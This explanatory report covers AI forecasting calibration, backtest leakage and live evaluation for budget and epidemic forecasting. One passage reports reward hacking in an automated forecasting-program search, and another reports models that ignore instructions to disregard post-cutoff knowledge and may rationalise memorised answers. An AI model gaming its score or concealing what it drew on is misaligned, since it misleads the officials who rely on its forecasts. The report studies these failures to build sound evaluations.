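Published tests mostly find AI systems overconfident, meaning their intervals contain the actual result less often than the stated probability implies. The shortfall ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. It depends heavily on what the system is forecasting and how far conditions differ from those in its training data, so a good score on one task is weak evidence of how the same system would do on a budget forecast.

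### Language models asked for a range

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how often language models' forecast ranges contain the correct value. The test consisted of 1,000 numerical questions, and each of the 11 models had to give a 90 per cent interval for every answer. The questions came from news articles about events between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. In the main version of the test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before answering.

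No model reached 90 per cent coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1 per cent, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 76.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.3. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5. Gemini therefore missed about twice as often as it should have, and DeepSeek nearly four times as often. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain Gemini's 11-point shortfall, but it could easily explain why Grok 4 scored higher than GPT-5.4.

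Some of the questions were also easier than real forecasts. One of the three printed examples asks how much climate finance developed nations agreed to provide each year by 2035, an amount negotiators had settled in November 2024. A model could remember the answer or look it up. If many questions were like this, coverage on open questions would be lower than the reported figures.

Coverage fell as the numbers got bigger. When the actual value was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80 per cent of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' coverage was below 65 per cent, and several were below 50. This looks bad for budget forecasts, though part of the drop may come from the researchers grouping questions by actual value. A forecast of 50,000 for a value that turned out to be 150,000 counts as a miss in the top group, so that group collects forecasts that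 were too low. The unit also matters, since a receipts forecast of £1.2 trillion is 1,200 in billions of pounds and 1,200,000,000,000 in pounds. A ministry could ask for the same forecasts in both units, and any difference in coverage would come from the model's trouble with writing large numbers rather than forecasting the economy.

Without the instruction to aim for 90 per cent, coverage fell from 75 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 67 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models also give ranges without stating a probability. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million.

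Qin and Andriushchenko ran four models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning helped some but not others. Between the lowest setting and the highest, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65 to 73 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points. GPT-5.1 rose from 77 to 78 and then fell to 76. The intervals therefore still need testing even when a government pays for the highest setting.

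An earlier test found a bigger shortfall. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on FermiEval, a set of estimation puzzles from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One puzzle is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the model answers with a power of ten. On 500 test questions, the models' 99 per cent intervals contained the answer about 65 per cent of the time. These were small, cheap models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the answer key is approximate, so even a perfect estimator would miss some. The puzzles also aren't forecasts. The more useful finding is that coverage barely changed whether the researchers asked for 90, 95 or 99 per cent intervals. A hospital that asked such a model for a 99th percentile to prepare for a rare surge would have learned little more than from its 90 per cent interval.

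### Whether newer models have closed the gap

AI forecasts have been close to well calibrated on at least one task. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before running experiments, and asked the models to predict the results. She used only papers whose findings became public after each model's training data ended, which left 1,459 results from 36 papers. Each model gave an 80 per cent interval for every result. For five of the models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, those intervals contained between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of results. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, they contained 65.3 per cent. Wider intervals tended to go with larger errors, so the width of an interval gave some indication of how hard a result was to predict.

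The newest model's figure comes from only 21 papers, and results within a paper tend to be similar, so the test could miss a moderate shortfall in coverage. The test also looked only at 80 per cent intervals. In QuantSightBench, the gap between stated and actual coverage widened as the stated probability rose, so a model can be well calibrated at 80 per cent and still overconfident at 95.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 took both tests, which helps separate the effect of better models from that of an easier task. GPT-5.1 fell about 15 points short in each. Opus 4.6 looked overconfident on the news questions, where it fell 16 points short, but nearly calibrated on the experiments, where it fell at most about five points short. Most economic experiments have small effects, and a model that has learned this pattern can estimate the likely spread well before reading the plan. Vivalt also told the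 models to allow for sampling error. Government borrowing has no such dependable spread, as 2020 showed.

Other tests from 2026 still find overconfidence. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 was fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about future science, but every model was overconfident on yes-or-no questions and on dates. *CausalDS* (2026) asked AI agents to estimate causal effects from data with 95 per cent intervals, and every model's intervals contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time. Each run produced only 7 or 34 such intervals, so the figure for any one model is rough, but the shortfall across all of them suggests a real tendency towards overconfidence. There seem to be no published QuantSightBench results for Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which would be the most direct test of whether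 the gap has closed for numbers in the news.

### The Czech inflation forest

The Czech National Bank has built an inflation model that produces a whole distribution, and its record shows how a model can pass a calibration test and still fail when it matters. Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, use a *quantile regression forest*. The program grows many decision trees, each of which sorts past months into groups with similar conditions, using 72 indicators such as producer prices and energy futures. To make a forecast, it runs today's conditions through every tree and gives each past month a weight according to how often the two land in the same group. The forecast distribution is then

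F(q) = Σ wᵢ × [1 if πᵢ ≤ q, otherwise 0],

where πᵢ is the inflation rate recorded for past month i and wᵢ is that month's weight. The weights add up to 1, and the 95th percentile is the value of q at which F reaches 0.95. Since every possible outcome is one that has already happened, the forest can't forecast a monthly rate above the highest in its training data.

The researchers trained the forest on data from May 2002 to December 2010 and forecast inflation 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. They then added a month of data and repeated the process until September 2025. They compared the forest with a linear model that also forecasts quantiles, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for a whole distribution that the WIS approximates. Lower scores are better. At three months the forest scored 0.284 and the linear model 0.298, and at twelve months they tied. Both models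 passed a test of whether their PIT values were evenly spread at all four horizons.

Yet during the surge of 2021 to 2023, annual inflation rose above the forest's 90 per cent interval for forecasts six months ahead. Inflation peaked at 18 per cent in September 2022.

Both results can be true because the test detects only large errors in calibration. With about 170 monthly forecasts, the ordinary version of the test rejects a model only if the share of outturns below some point in the forecast differs from the stated share by more than about 10 percentage points (1.36 / √170 ≈ 0.104). A well-calibrated model would have 5 per cent of outturns above its 95th percentile, or eight or nine months. This one could have had 15 per cent, or about 26 months, which is roughly as long as the surge lasted, and still passed. The test also looked at monthly inflation, while the annual rate adds up several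 months, so small misses in the same direction become a large one.

The forest's intervals widened once the surge months entered the training data. Blaha and colleagues conclude that the forest is now better prepared for high inflation, but they checked this on months the model had already learned from. That is weak evidence, because a forest should do well on its own training data. They also improved its point forecast by moving it towards the upper or lower quantiles based on its errors over the past year. This cut the typical error three months ahead from 0.731 to 0.669 percentage points but did not change the interval.

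The bank's governor, who co-wrote the paper, told an audience at MIT that the previous generation of models had failed, and recommended the forest because it quantifies the risk that inflation will accelerate again (Michl (2026), in *Governor's Lecture at MIT*). The estimate of that risk depends on the forest's upper percentiles, the part of the forecast that failed in 2021.

### A GDP model with no interval

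The same bank has a random forest that estimates current-quarter GDP growth from early indicators such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank has run it live since 2023, giving the model and the economists the same data on the same day. The model's average error was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the economists, who combined all the bank's models with their own judgement.

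This is a prospective test, which makes it better evidence than most studies of past data. It covers at most about 15 quarters, so the difference of 0.01 points is too small to show which forecaster is better. Average error also doesn't measure calibration. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 0.22 means that a 90 per cent interval has to extend about 0.45 points either side of the forecast. If the model instead gave intervals of 0.25 points either side, its average error would be the same, but the intervals would contain the outcome only about 64 per cent of the time. The bank already gets quantiles from its inflation forest, so it could probably do the same for GDP with little extra work and start collecting a record of their calibration.

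### Epidemics and other trained models

Neural networks can fit most epidemic curves, so the hard test is a season unlike those they were trained on. In *EPI-SST*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast flu-like illness in the United States through the 2019–20 season, which COVID-19 disrupted. They made 33 weekly forecasts, each three weeks ahead, with their own network and three established ones. The established networks' intervals were consistently too narrow, while the new network's intervals contained the actual values close to as often as stated. Its calibration error, which summarizes the gap between stated and actual coverage, was about a fifth of the best established network's.

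That ratio comes from a single training run. Over three runs, the new network's error was a little under half the best rival's. Forecasts three weeks ahead also overlap, so one season provides perhaps 11 separate tests. For COVID-19 deaths, the new network was the worst calibrated of the four at six weeks ahead, although it had the best CRPS because its forecasts were closer to the actual number of deaths. A hospital that chose a system by its overall score could therefore get unreliable intervals at the horizon it plans for.

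Researchers have tried language models on hospital data too, mostly without intervals. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) gave a model the last eight weeks of COVID-19 hospitalisations in each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked it to forecast the next week's figure. In the counties with the most patients, its average error was 19.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for a simple smoothing formula. In the counties with the fewest, it was 25.4 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for repeating the previous week's number.

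The paper calls some of its forecasts well calibrated, by which it means only that their average error was close to zero. Forecasts that were 50 patients too high one week and 50 too low the next would qualify. The paper states that it produces no prediction intervals, so an auditor who searched it for the word "calibrated" would be misled. *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a much wider scope, covering 79 diseases in China and the United States, but scores only point errors. The French study of social contacts did report coverage, but from a single wave.

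A ministry with little data of its own would be tempted to buy a general-purpose forecasting model, which engineers train on many kinds of data so that it can forecast series outside its training data. The 80 per cent intervals of one small model of this kind, *TinyCast* (2026), contained 68.0 per cent of outturns across a standard set of 97 forecasting tasks.

Some trained models are better calibrated than the methods they would replace. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compared a neural network with a Bayesian statistical model of the type the United Nations uses. In countries with moderately low fertility, the Bayesian model's 80 per cent intervals contained only about 63 per cent of outcomes in the last five years of the forecasts, because its forecasts were too high. In countries with very low fertility, the neural network's coverage stayed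 close to 80 per cent.

### Why the intervals are too narrow

The Czech forest model is the clearest case of a model that learned from a calm period. Inflation rose above the range in its training data, so its forecast was bound to miss. But the linear model, which can forecast beyond its data, did no better during the surge, probably because it had learned relationships that held only when inflation was low. In the flu study, all four networks learned from the same earlier seasons and only one kept its coverage, which suggests that a model's design can make up for some of what its data lack. Calm training data can't be the main reason language models fell short, because their training text covers the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and the questions they were asked were about ordinary news.

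A second possible cause is the *loss function*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Training a model to minimise its average squared error teaches it to predict a central value but not the tails. Training on a proper score removes that problem, but extreme cases are still scarce. In 200 months of inflation data, only about ten are above the 95th percentile, and all ten may come from one episode. The flu study gives mixed evidence. The three older networks were trained to predict probabilities, not just point values, but their intervals were still too narrow. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to their loss function to keep the predicted spread near a reference level. When they removed it in a test on COVID-19 hospital admissions, calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.071 and the CRPS got worse by two thirds. The choice of loss function therefore matters a lot, but they designed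 the penalty to stop the network inflating its uncertainty to cover a few large errors, which is a different fault from failing to predict the tails.

The explanation specific to language models is that they have learned to sound sure. People who rate answers during training may prefer firm ones, and a model could learn to give narrow ranges along with confident prose. Epstein and colleagues have the best evidence on this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so when the answer is a single whole number, those probabilities amount to a forecast distribution. The researchers built intervals from these probabilities and compared those intervals with the ones GPT-4o mini wrote when asked.

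| Stated probability | Coverage of the intervals the model wrote | Coverage of intervals built from its internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Most of the shortfall disappears, so the model's written ranges left out uncertainty that its internal probabilities contained. At 90 per cent, however, the wider intervals had a worse interval score, 33.3 against 27.9, because the added penalty for width exceeded the reduction in the penalty for misses.

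Epstein and colleagues offer a different account, which they call a perception tunnel. Suppose that each time a model answers, it considers only a slice of its own distribution containing a share β of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole. If it then states an interval with probability c, and the full distribution is right, the coverage is

coverage = c × β.

If β were two thirds, intervals of 90, 95 and 99 per cent would have coverage of 60, 63 and 66 per cent, roughly matching the flat pattern in the table. But the theory allows β to vary from question to question, so it can fit almost any result, including the difference between Opus 4.6's two scores.

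Whichever account is right, how people ask for the interval seems to matter. Stating the target probability added about seven percentage points of coverage in QuantSightBench. Models did much better in Vivalt's study, where they had to supply several quantiles and allow for two kinds of uncertainty. A manner learned in training can't fully explain AI overconfidence, since TinyCast and the older flu networks were not trained to hold conversations.

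### Budgets

None of these studies measured how often an AI system's intervals in a live budget forecast contained the actual tax receipts, spending or borrowing. The Czech GDP comparison used live forecasts without intervals. The language-model tests included intervals, but none of the eight subject categories in QuantSightBench is public finance. *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes the Czech bank's trial of AI models for inflation as a demonstration with no definitive conclusions.

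The horizons are also too short for fiscal targets, which apply three to five years out. The flu and COVID-19 networks forecast up to eight weeks ahead, the Czech forest forecasts a year ahead, and the news questions resolved within about five months of the last article available to the models. In a ministry, officials would also adjust the system's output before publishing it, so the published interval might be better or worse than the original. Nobody seems to have compared the two for an AI system.

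A ministry could start filling this gap with little effort by scoring short-term forecasts. A system that forecast monthly receipts from eight taxes would produce 96 scored intervals in a year. If the misses for different taxes in the same month had a correlation of 0.3, those intervals would provide about as much information as 31 independent results, enough to expose gross overconfidence. The first result for the five-year forecast would arrive in 2031.

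## Testing an AI system before it is used

A ministry deciding whether to adopt an AI system can't wait years to see how accurate the system's forecasts are, so it will rely heavily on a *backtest*. The system forecasts past periods, and an evaluator compares those forecasts with recorded outcomes. Backtests are quick and cheap, but they often make the system look more accurate than it is. A common reason is *leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date enters the test.

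A sound test has four steps. The evaluator freezes the system, rebuilds the data as they stood on each past forecast date, compares the system with a simple baseline and with the current official forecast, and then runs it live beside the official forecast before anyone relies on it. Failing to rebuild the data can be enough to make a test show an improvement that doesn't exist. This happened with a Google forecasting system that has since done well in a live test.

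### Freezing the system

Freezing a system means fixing everything that can change its forecasts, including the model version, code, settings, any written instructions or search tools, and the rule staff use to adjust the output. If developers can change these after seeing the test results, they will tend to produce a system that fits the test years, and its score will be a poor guide to its performance in the next year.

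An unchanged language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same questions about past US GDP growth, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. A simple model would give identical answers at that setting, but only 42 per cent of pairs of answers matched over their first 50 characters. The growth estimates for a given quarter had a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points, barely below the 0.79 at the default setting. An evaluator therefore needs to decide in advance how many runs to do and how to combine them, and to keep every output.

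### How Google's system writes a forecasting program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). Users give a language model a description of the task, the data and the score to improve, which for epidemics was the weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better). They can also suggest an idea to try, such as a one-line summary of another team's method. The model writes a program, and ERA runs it on past weeks and calculates its score. ERA then picks one of the programs tried so far and gives it back to the model with its score, and the model writes a new version. In the COVID-19 test, this cycle ran 2,000 times per search.

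If ERA always worked on the current best program, the search could get stuck. It instead picks the program with the highest value of

rank + c × (1 / n) × √N / (1 + V).

Rank is higher for programs with better scores, and n is the number of programs so far. V is one plus the number of programs descended from this one, N is the sum of V over all programs, and c, which the team set at 1, controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as V grows, so after many attempts to improve a good program, the search turns to a weaker one that it has rarely tried to improve.

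The test covered weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season, for the current week and the next three. For each forecasting period, ERA ran a new search, kept the program that had scored best over the previous six weeks and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. Because the program changed during the season, an evaluator would have to freeze the search procedure and the language model behind it rather than any one program. Scoring only the later weeks was a good safeguard, because the program that scores best out of 2,000 over six weeks does so partly by luck, and its score on those weeks exaggerates its skill.

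ERA's average weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, was 25.9, 11 per cent better than the 29.1 of the CDC's ensemble. Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 AI-written strategies, most of them hybrids of two existing methods, beat the ensemble. The evidence for this second claim is much weaker because it comes from three forecast dates in April 2025. Three dates, four horizons and 52 places make 624 forecasts, but errors tend to be correlated across states, so each date provides only about as much evidence as three independent results.

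### An 11 per cent gain from corrected data

Hospitals report late and correct their earlier reports, so the latest figure on the day of a forecast often changes later. The teams in the CDC's hub had to work from these provisional figures every week. ERA's backtest used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, by which time hospitals had corrected most of the season's figures. If a state had reported 60 admissions on the forecast date and later raised the figure to 100, the CDC's ensemble would have started from 60 and ERA from 100.

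Aygün and colleagues say in their methods section that they ignored possible differences of this kind. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much the differences mattered. They obtained the forecasts from the Google team and sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised.

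| Later change in the last available figure | Share of cases | ERA's WIS divided by the CDC ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble scored about the same when corrections barely changed the figure, but ERA scored 31 per cent better when they changed it by more than a quarter. The nine cases with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, account for a fifth of ERA's total gain over the ensemble. In those cases, the mean weighted interval score was 88 for ERA and 189 for the ensemble. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28 per cent of the gain, and reporting is especially unreliable over the holidays.

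The Google team had argued that the improvement came from better prediction, not a statistical artefact. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of it. The table mostly supports them, although ERA was also 8 per cent better where the figure changed by only 1 to 5 per cent. Bracher and Funk did not rerun ERA's search on the original data, so nobody knows what it would have scored in a fair test. It could have done worse than the ensemble. ERA chose its programs using corrected data, so allowing for incomplete reports would not have improved a program's score.

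An evaluator can apply the same check to any backtest, since the check needs only the provisional and final figures for each period. If the system's advantage grows with the size of the correction, leakage is the likely explanation.

Keeping later data revisions out of a backtest is harder because someone must have saved the old data. The Philadelphia Fed keeps every monthly version of the main US economic series. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used that archive to test estimates of current US growth and inflation. They used a single data vintage for each of 150 monthly forecasts and scored the forecasts against the first published figures. A government without such an archive should start saving copies now, because a fair backtest can go back only as far as the copies do.

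### Two forecasts to beat

Comparing the system with a simple baseline shows whether it has any skill, and comparing it with the official forecast shows whether switching to it would help. All three forecasts have to use the same information, with the same cutoff date. A backtest against the OBR's forecasts, for example, should withhold from the system any policy that ministers announced after the OBR closed its forecast. The Czech National Bank's live GDP comparison met this condition.

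Researchers sometimes leave out the baseline or barely mention it. Arunkumar and colleagues, by contrast, report that their GDP model did not beat a running average of past growth, so they warn against reading much into small differences between its versions. A system that beats the baseline but loses narrowly to the official forecast may still be useful. The evaluator should check whether an average of the two is more accurate than either alone, as it was when researchers combined Google Flu Trends with the CDC's figures.

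The evaluator should write down the pass mark before running any tests. The pass mark should specify the horizon, the scale, the required coverage and the size of the improvement that would justify a change.

### A live season

For the 2025–26 season, Google entered a revised system in the CDC's forecast hubs. This was a *prospective test*, in which forecasters record their forecasts before the outcomes exist, so later data could not leak into them. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). RSV was hard to forecast because there was little past data to learn from.

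Google's team submitted flu forecasts every week from November 2025, for every state and up to four weeks ahead, and joined the COVID-19 hub late that year (Google Research, 2026). By the end of April the system was at or near the top of the public leaderboards for both diseases. RSV had no public leaderboard, so that result rested on Google's internal analysis. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the results. His involvement is less worrying because the forecasts are public and anyone can score them again against the CDC's counts. Bracher and Funk, who found the fault in the backtest, call the live performance convincing.

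The live result is good evidence for the revised system. It does not show that the backtest was reliable, because the 2024/25 version chose a single program for each period, while the new one averages several. The result also covers only one season, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) found that individual models' performance varied from season to season, while the ensemble ranked near the top every year. For flu, Google's model was partly compared with itself, because the CDC included its forecasts in the ensemble. The effect was probably small, since the ensemble combined several dozen forecasts.

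Martinson and colleagues also found that the choice of score determined whether the search produced programs that scored better without doing the intended job any better, a problem computer scientists call *reward hacking*. In experiments on past data, using a score based on the logarithms of the counts prevented it. This is probably because a few large states dominate the average on the ordinary scale, so a search that tries thousands of programs can gain by fitting those states and neglecting the rest. The team also added an automated judge to check that each program still followed the scientific theory it was meant to implement.

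Public leaderboards also rank forecasts by the weighted interval score (WIS) on the log scale, so Google's system was judged on much the same measure it had learned to improve. A hospital planning beds should therefore rescore the forecasts on the ordinary scale. Anyone running an automated search should leave at least one measure out of it, such as 90 per cent coverage during surges, and check that measure only at the end.

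### When the training text includes the outcome

A second leak is specific to language models, and using old data vintages does not remove it. Developers train a model on text written up to some date before its release. If an evaluator asks a 2026 model to forecast inflation for 2022, the answer may be in its training text, even if the evaluator supplies only data from 2021.

Models can recall a good deal of economic history. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5, without internet access, reproduced US unemployment and consumer price inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War. It was much less accurate on GDP growth, mixing first estimates with later revisions even when the researchers asked for one or the other. Revised data can therefore enter a test through the model's memory even when the evaluator has supplied the original figures. *Detecting Lookahead Bias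 in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier work in which models often reproduced past figures almost verbatim, even when researchers disguised the data or told the model to respect a cut-off date.

Researchers often rely on instructing a model to ignore what it knows from after a given date. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, devised a way to check whether a model obeys. Their example prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, supplies a few current statistics, forbids any other knowledge from after 15 May 2002 and asks for the US Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead. They collect many answers, then repeat the test with the same statistics and cut-off but change the stated date to well after the model's release. A model that obeys the instruction has the same usable information both times, so the two sets of forecasts should match.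 None of the models they tested passed.

The model Kimi-K2 cited the Federal Reserve's habits in the 1990s, reasoned that the Fed would raise rates by a quarter of a point at each of its next eight meetings, and arrived at 5.0 per cent. The Fed did exactly that, but an evaluator can't tell from the model's explanation whether it reasoned well or produced an argument for a figure that was in its training text.

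Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that passing the test would not prove that a model is free of leaked outcomes. They add that a backtest could be too favourable even if no outcome had leaked. The model has learned much of the background to past years, such as speeches and policy debates, but it will lack that background for the months after its release.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured memory more directly. They gave models only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter was above or below 2 per cent. For comparison, they used small models trained only on text from before a fixed date. Six of seven modern models did better than the small models that could not have known the answer. Random guessing, which scores 0.5 on the scale used, would be too low a benchmark. Strong quarters cluster in certain eras, so models that could not have known most of the answers still scored up to 0.64.

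### The Czech inflation trial

The Czech National Bank tested OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 on Czech inflation. For each quarter from the start of 2019, staff told the model to assume it had "no access to any later information" and asked it to forecast inflation a year ahead. Nothing else kept the models from using later information, and because both came out in 2024, their training text covered most of the forecast period. The bank compared their root mean square errors with those of its own core model and of financial market analysts.

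| Period | Bank's core model | Market analysts | OpenAI o1 | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period, 2020 Q1–2024 Q3 | 5.48 | 6.63 | 5.28 | 6.19 |
| Stable inflation, to 2021 Q1 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| High inflation, 2021 Q2–2023 Q1 | 8.41 | 9.99 | 7.94 | 9.05 |
| Return to target, from 2023 Q2 | 0.50 | 2.31 | 1.81 | 3.45 |

Over the whole period o1 ranked first, but almost entirely because of the eight quarters of high inflation. Those quarters account for about 95 per cent of o1's total squared error and 99 per cent of the core model's. Over the other eleven quarters, the core model's error was about 0.65 points and o1's was about 1.5.

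o1's forecasts during the surge were off by about eight points, so it was clearly not reciting the outcome from memory. But a faint association between 2022 and high prices would be enough to produce an advantage of half a point. For most of 2021 o1 forecast rising inflation while the analysts expected a quick return to target. Either partial memory or good judgement would explain that, and the trial cannot distinguish between them. The bank itself warned that such models are less reliable on data from outside their training. Even so, by June 2025 a TikTok video was claiming that the bank would forecast inflation with ChatGPT, which Lead Stories' *Czech Central Bank Did NOT Announce It Would Use AI To Forecast* (2025) corrected.

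The trial borrowed its method from *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024), which found that Google's PaLM model had smaller errors than American professional forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023. The paper described those forecasts as "in-sample", meaning that the model's training data covered the same years. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a San Francisco Fed paper, later compared ChatGPT's forecasts of the past with its live forecasts. Its forecasts of the past were about as accurate as existing benchmarks, but its live forecasts of US inflation were "largely inaccurate and stale".

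Language models can sometimes make good live forecasts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four AI agents estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until each official release, for releases between December 2025 and May 2026. The best agent, built on GPT-5, tied with Bloomberg's survey of economists on a score that weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. The agents could search the web and were estimating a period that had almost ended, which is much easier than forecasting next year. When the researchers let an agent continue after a release, its estimates jumped to the official figure. An agent with web search could look up the official figure in the same way during a backtest.

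The clean way to test a language model is to score it only on outturns published after its release date. The release date is safer to use than the developer's stated training cut-off, which can be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve documents in one open model's training text stopped a year before its stated cut-off. Another option is to use models trained only on text up to a fixed date, but these are far smaller than the models a ministry would want to use.

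### What counts as a new system

A live forecasting record is evidence only about the version of the system that produced it, and small changes can matter. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three arrangements. On a scale where 0 equals the economists' survey and higher is better, the model scored −0.080 with plain instructions, −0.055 with a financial plug-in, and +0.020 as a team in which one agent delegated to a researcher and a checker. Two months is a short test, and the plug-in's gain could be chance, but the team got the direction of surprises right 54 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for the plain version.

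An evaluator can check whether an updated version counts as a new system by running a saved set of perhaps 200 past inputs through the old and updated versions several times each. The updated version counts as new if its forecasts differ from the old version's by more than the old version's forecasts for the same input vary between runs. The check doesn't use outcomes, so a model gains no advantage from having memorised them.

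| Change | New system? | What the ministry should do |
|---|---|---|
| New data pass through the same code | No | Continue scoring |
| Staff refit the model on a schedule fixed before the trial | No | Continue scoring, and keep each fitted version |
| The supplier replaces the model, even under the same name | Yes | Start a new live trial |
| Staff change the instructions, tools or number of agents | Yes, if the stored inputs give different forecasts | Start a new live trial |
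| Developers fix a bug | Yes, if the stored inputs give different forecasts | Repeat the backtest, then decide whether a new live trial is needed |
| Statisticians redefine the series | Yes, for that series | Repeat the backtest once past figures exist on the new definition |

This rule keeps governments on old models, and suppliers will object to that. Eliseev and Seleznev note that models more than two months old rarely appear in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site. A ministry that switched models often enough to keep up would never build up a record. A new language model also can't just repeat the old one's trial, because its training text may include the outcomes that the old one had to forecast without knowing them.

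The best compromise is to keep using the old version while the new one runs beside it. This requires a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the old version available. ERA's approach has an advantage here because it produces ordinary code, which a government can store and run after the supplier has withdrawn the language model that wrote it.

### How long a live trial must run

A weekly epidemic forecasting system needs to be tested over at least one complete season, starting before admissions rise, because a trial that misses the surge leaves out the weeks that matter most. A 20-week season of state forecasts is equivalent to about 64 independent results, which is enough to reveal serious overconfidence. A single hospital group gets only about 20 results from the same season, so it would need two or three seasons for a comparable test. One good season seems enough for a system to join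 an ensemble, as Google's did. A system should not replace the official forecast until it has been tested for a second season, preferably one with a different pattern, since Bracher and Funk stress that relative performance can fluctuate markedly over time.

Economic forecasts take far longer to judge. Arunkumar and colleagues calculated that, with 150 monthly forecasts covering 50 quarters, their test would detect a 9 to 13 per cent gap in typical error only four times in five, and smaller gaps less often. Halving the smallest detectable gap requires a record roughly four times as long, so detecting a 5 per cent improvement as reliably would take about 40 to 85 years.

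Forecasting more often doesn't solve the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-5 estimated one quarter's GDP every hour, which produced 1,423 simulated bets, but they were all on the same GDP figure.

For annual forecasts, a live trial of practical length can show that an AI system is badly overconfident or much worse than the official forecast, but not that it is better. Two years seems a sensible minimum, because it covers two budget rounds and gives time to score the monthly components. Monthly forecasts of eight taxes would by then provide the equivalent of about 62 independent results. Those results would not directly test forecasts for the third or fifth year, when fiscal targets usually apply. For those years, a ministry should keep basing its decisions on the official forecast and publish the AI forecast beside it to start building a record.

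## Correcting intervals that are too narrow or too wide

If a live trial shows that a system's 90 per cent intervals contain only 75 per cent of outturns, a ministry can keep the system and correct the intervals, since the central forecast may still be good. Statisticians can do this without retraining the model. They can set the width from past errors, as budget offices do, or combine several models into an ensemble. They can also use *conformal prediction*, which ranks past errors to find a width with a provable coverage rate. Each method assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respect.

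### Intervals built from past errors

The US Congressional Budget Office bases the ranges around its economic forecasts on its past errors (CBO 2023). It calculates the root mean square error of all its winter forecasts since 1976, which is 1.2 percentage points for average growth over five years. If errors average zero and follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than the root mean square error, and 90 per cent are smaller than 1.645 times that figure. The central forecast in February 2023 was 1.9 per cent, so the office gave a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.6 and 3.1 per cent.

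Some forecasts are too high or too low on average. CBO's two-year forecasts of ten-year interest rates have been too high by an average of 0.4 percentage points, with a root mean square error of 0.8. For a series this biased, the office drops the sixth of errors that were furthest too high and the sixth that were furthest too low, then sets the range at half of the remaining spread, 0.6 points, on either side of its forecast. That is reasonable if the bias has ended. If it continues, and errors otherwise follow a bell curve, the range will contain the actual rate only about 54 per cent of the time instead of 67. A forecaster who expects the bias to persist should also move the central forecast.

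The hardest choice is how to treat extreme years, because the root mean square error gives large errors extra weight. US inflation in 2021 and 2022 averaged more than four percentage points above CBO's forecast from early 2021. Leaving out that one error, of the 41 in the record, would cut the root mean square error from 1.1 points to about 0.9.

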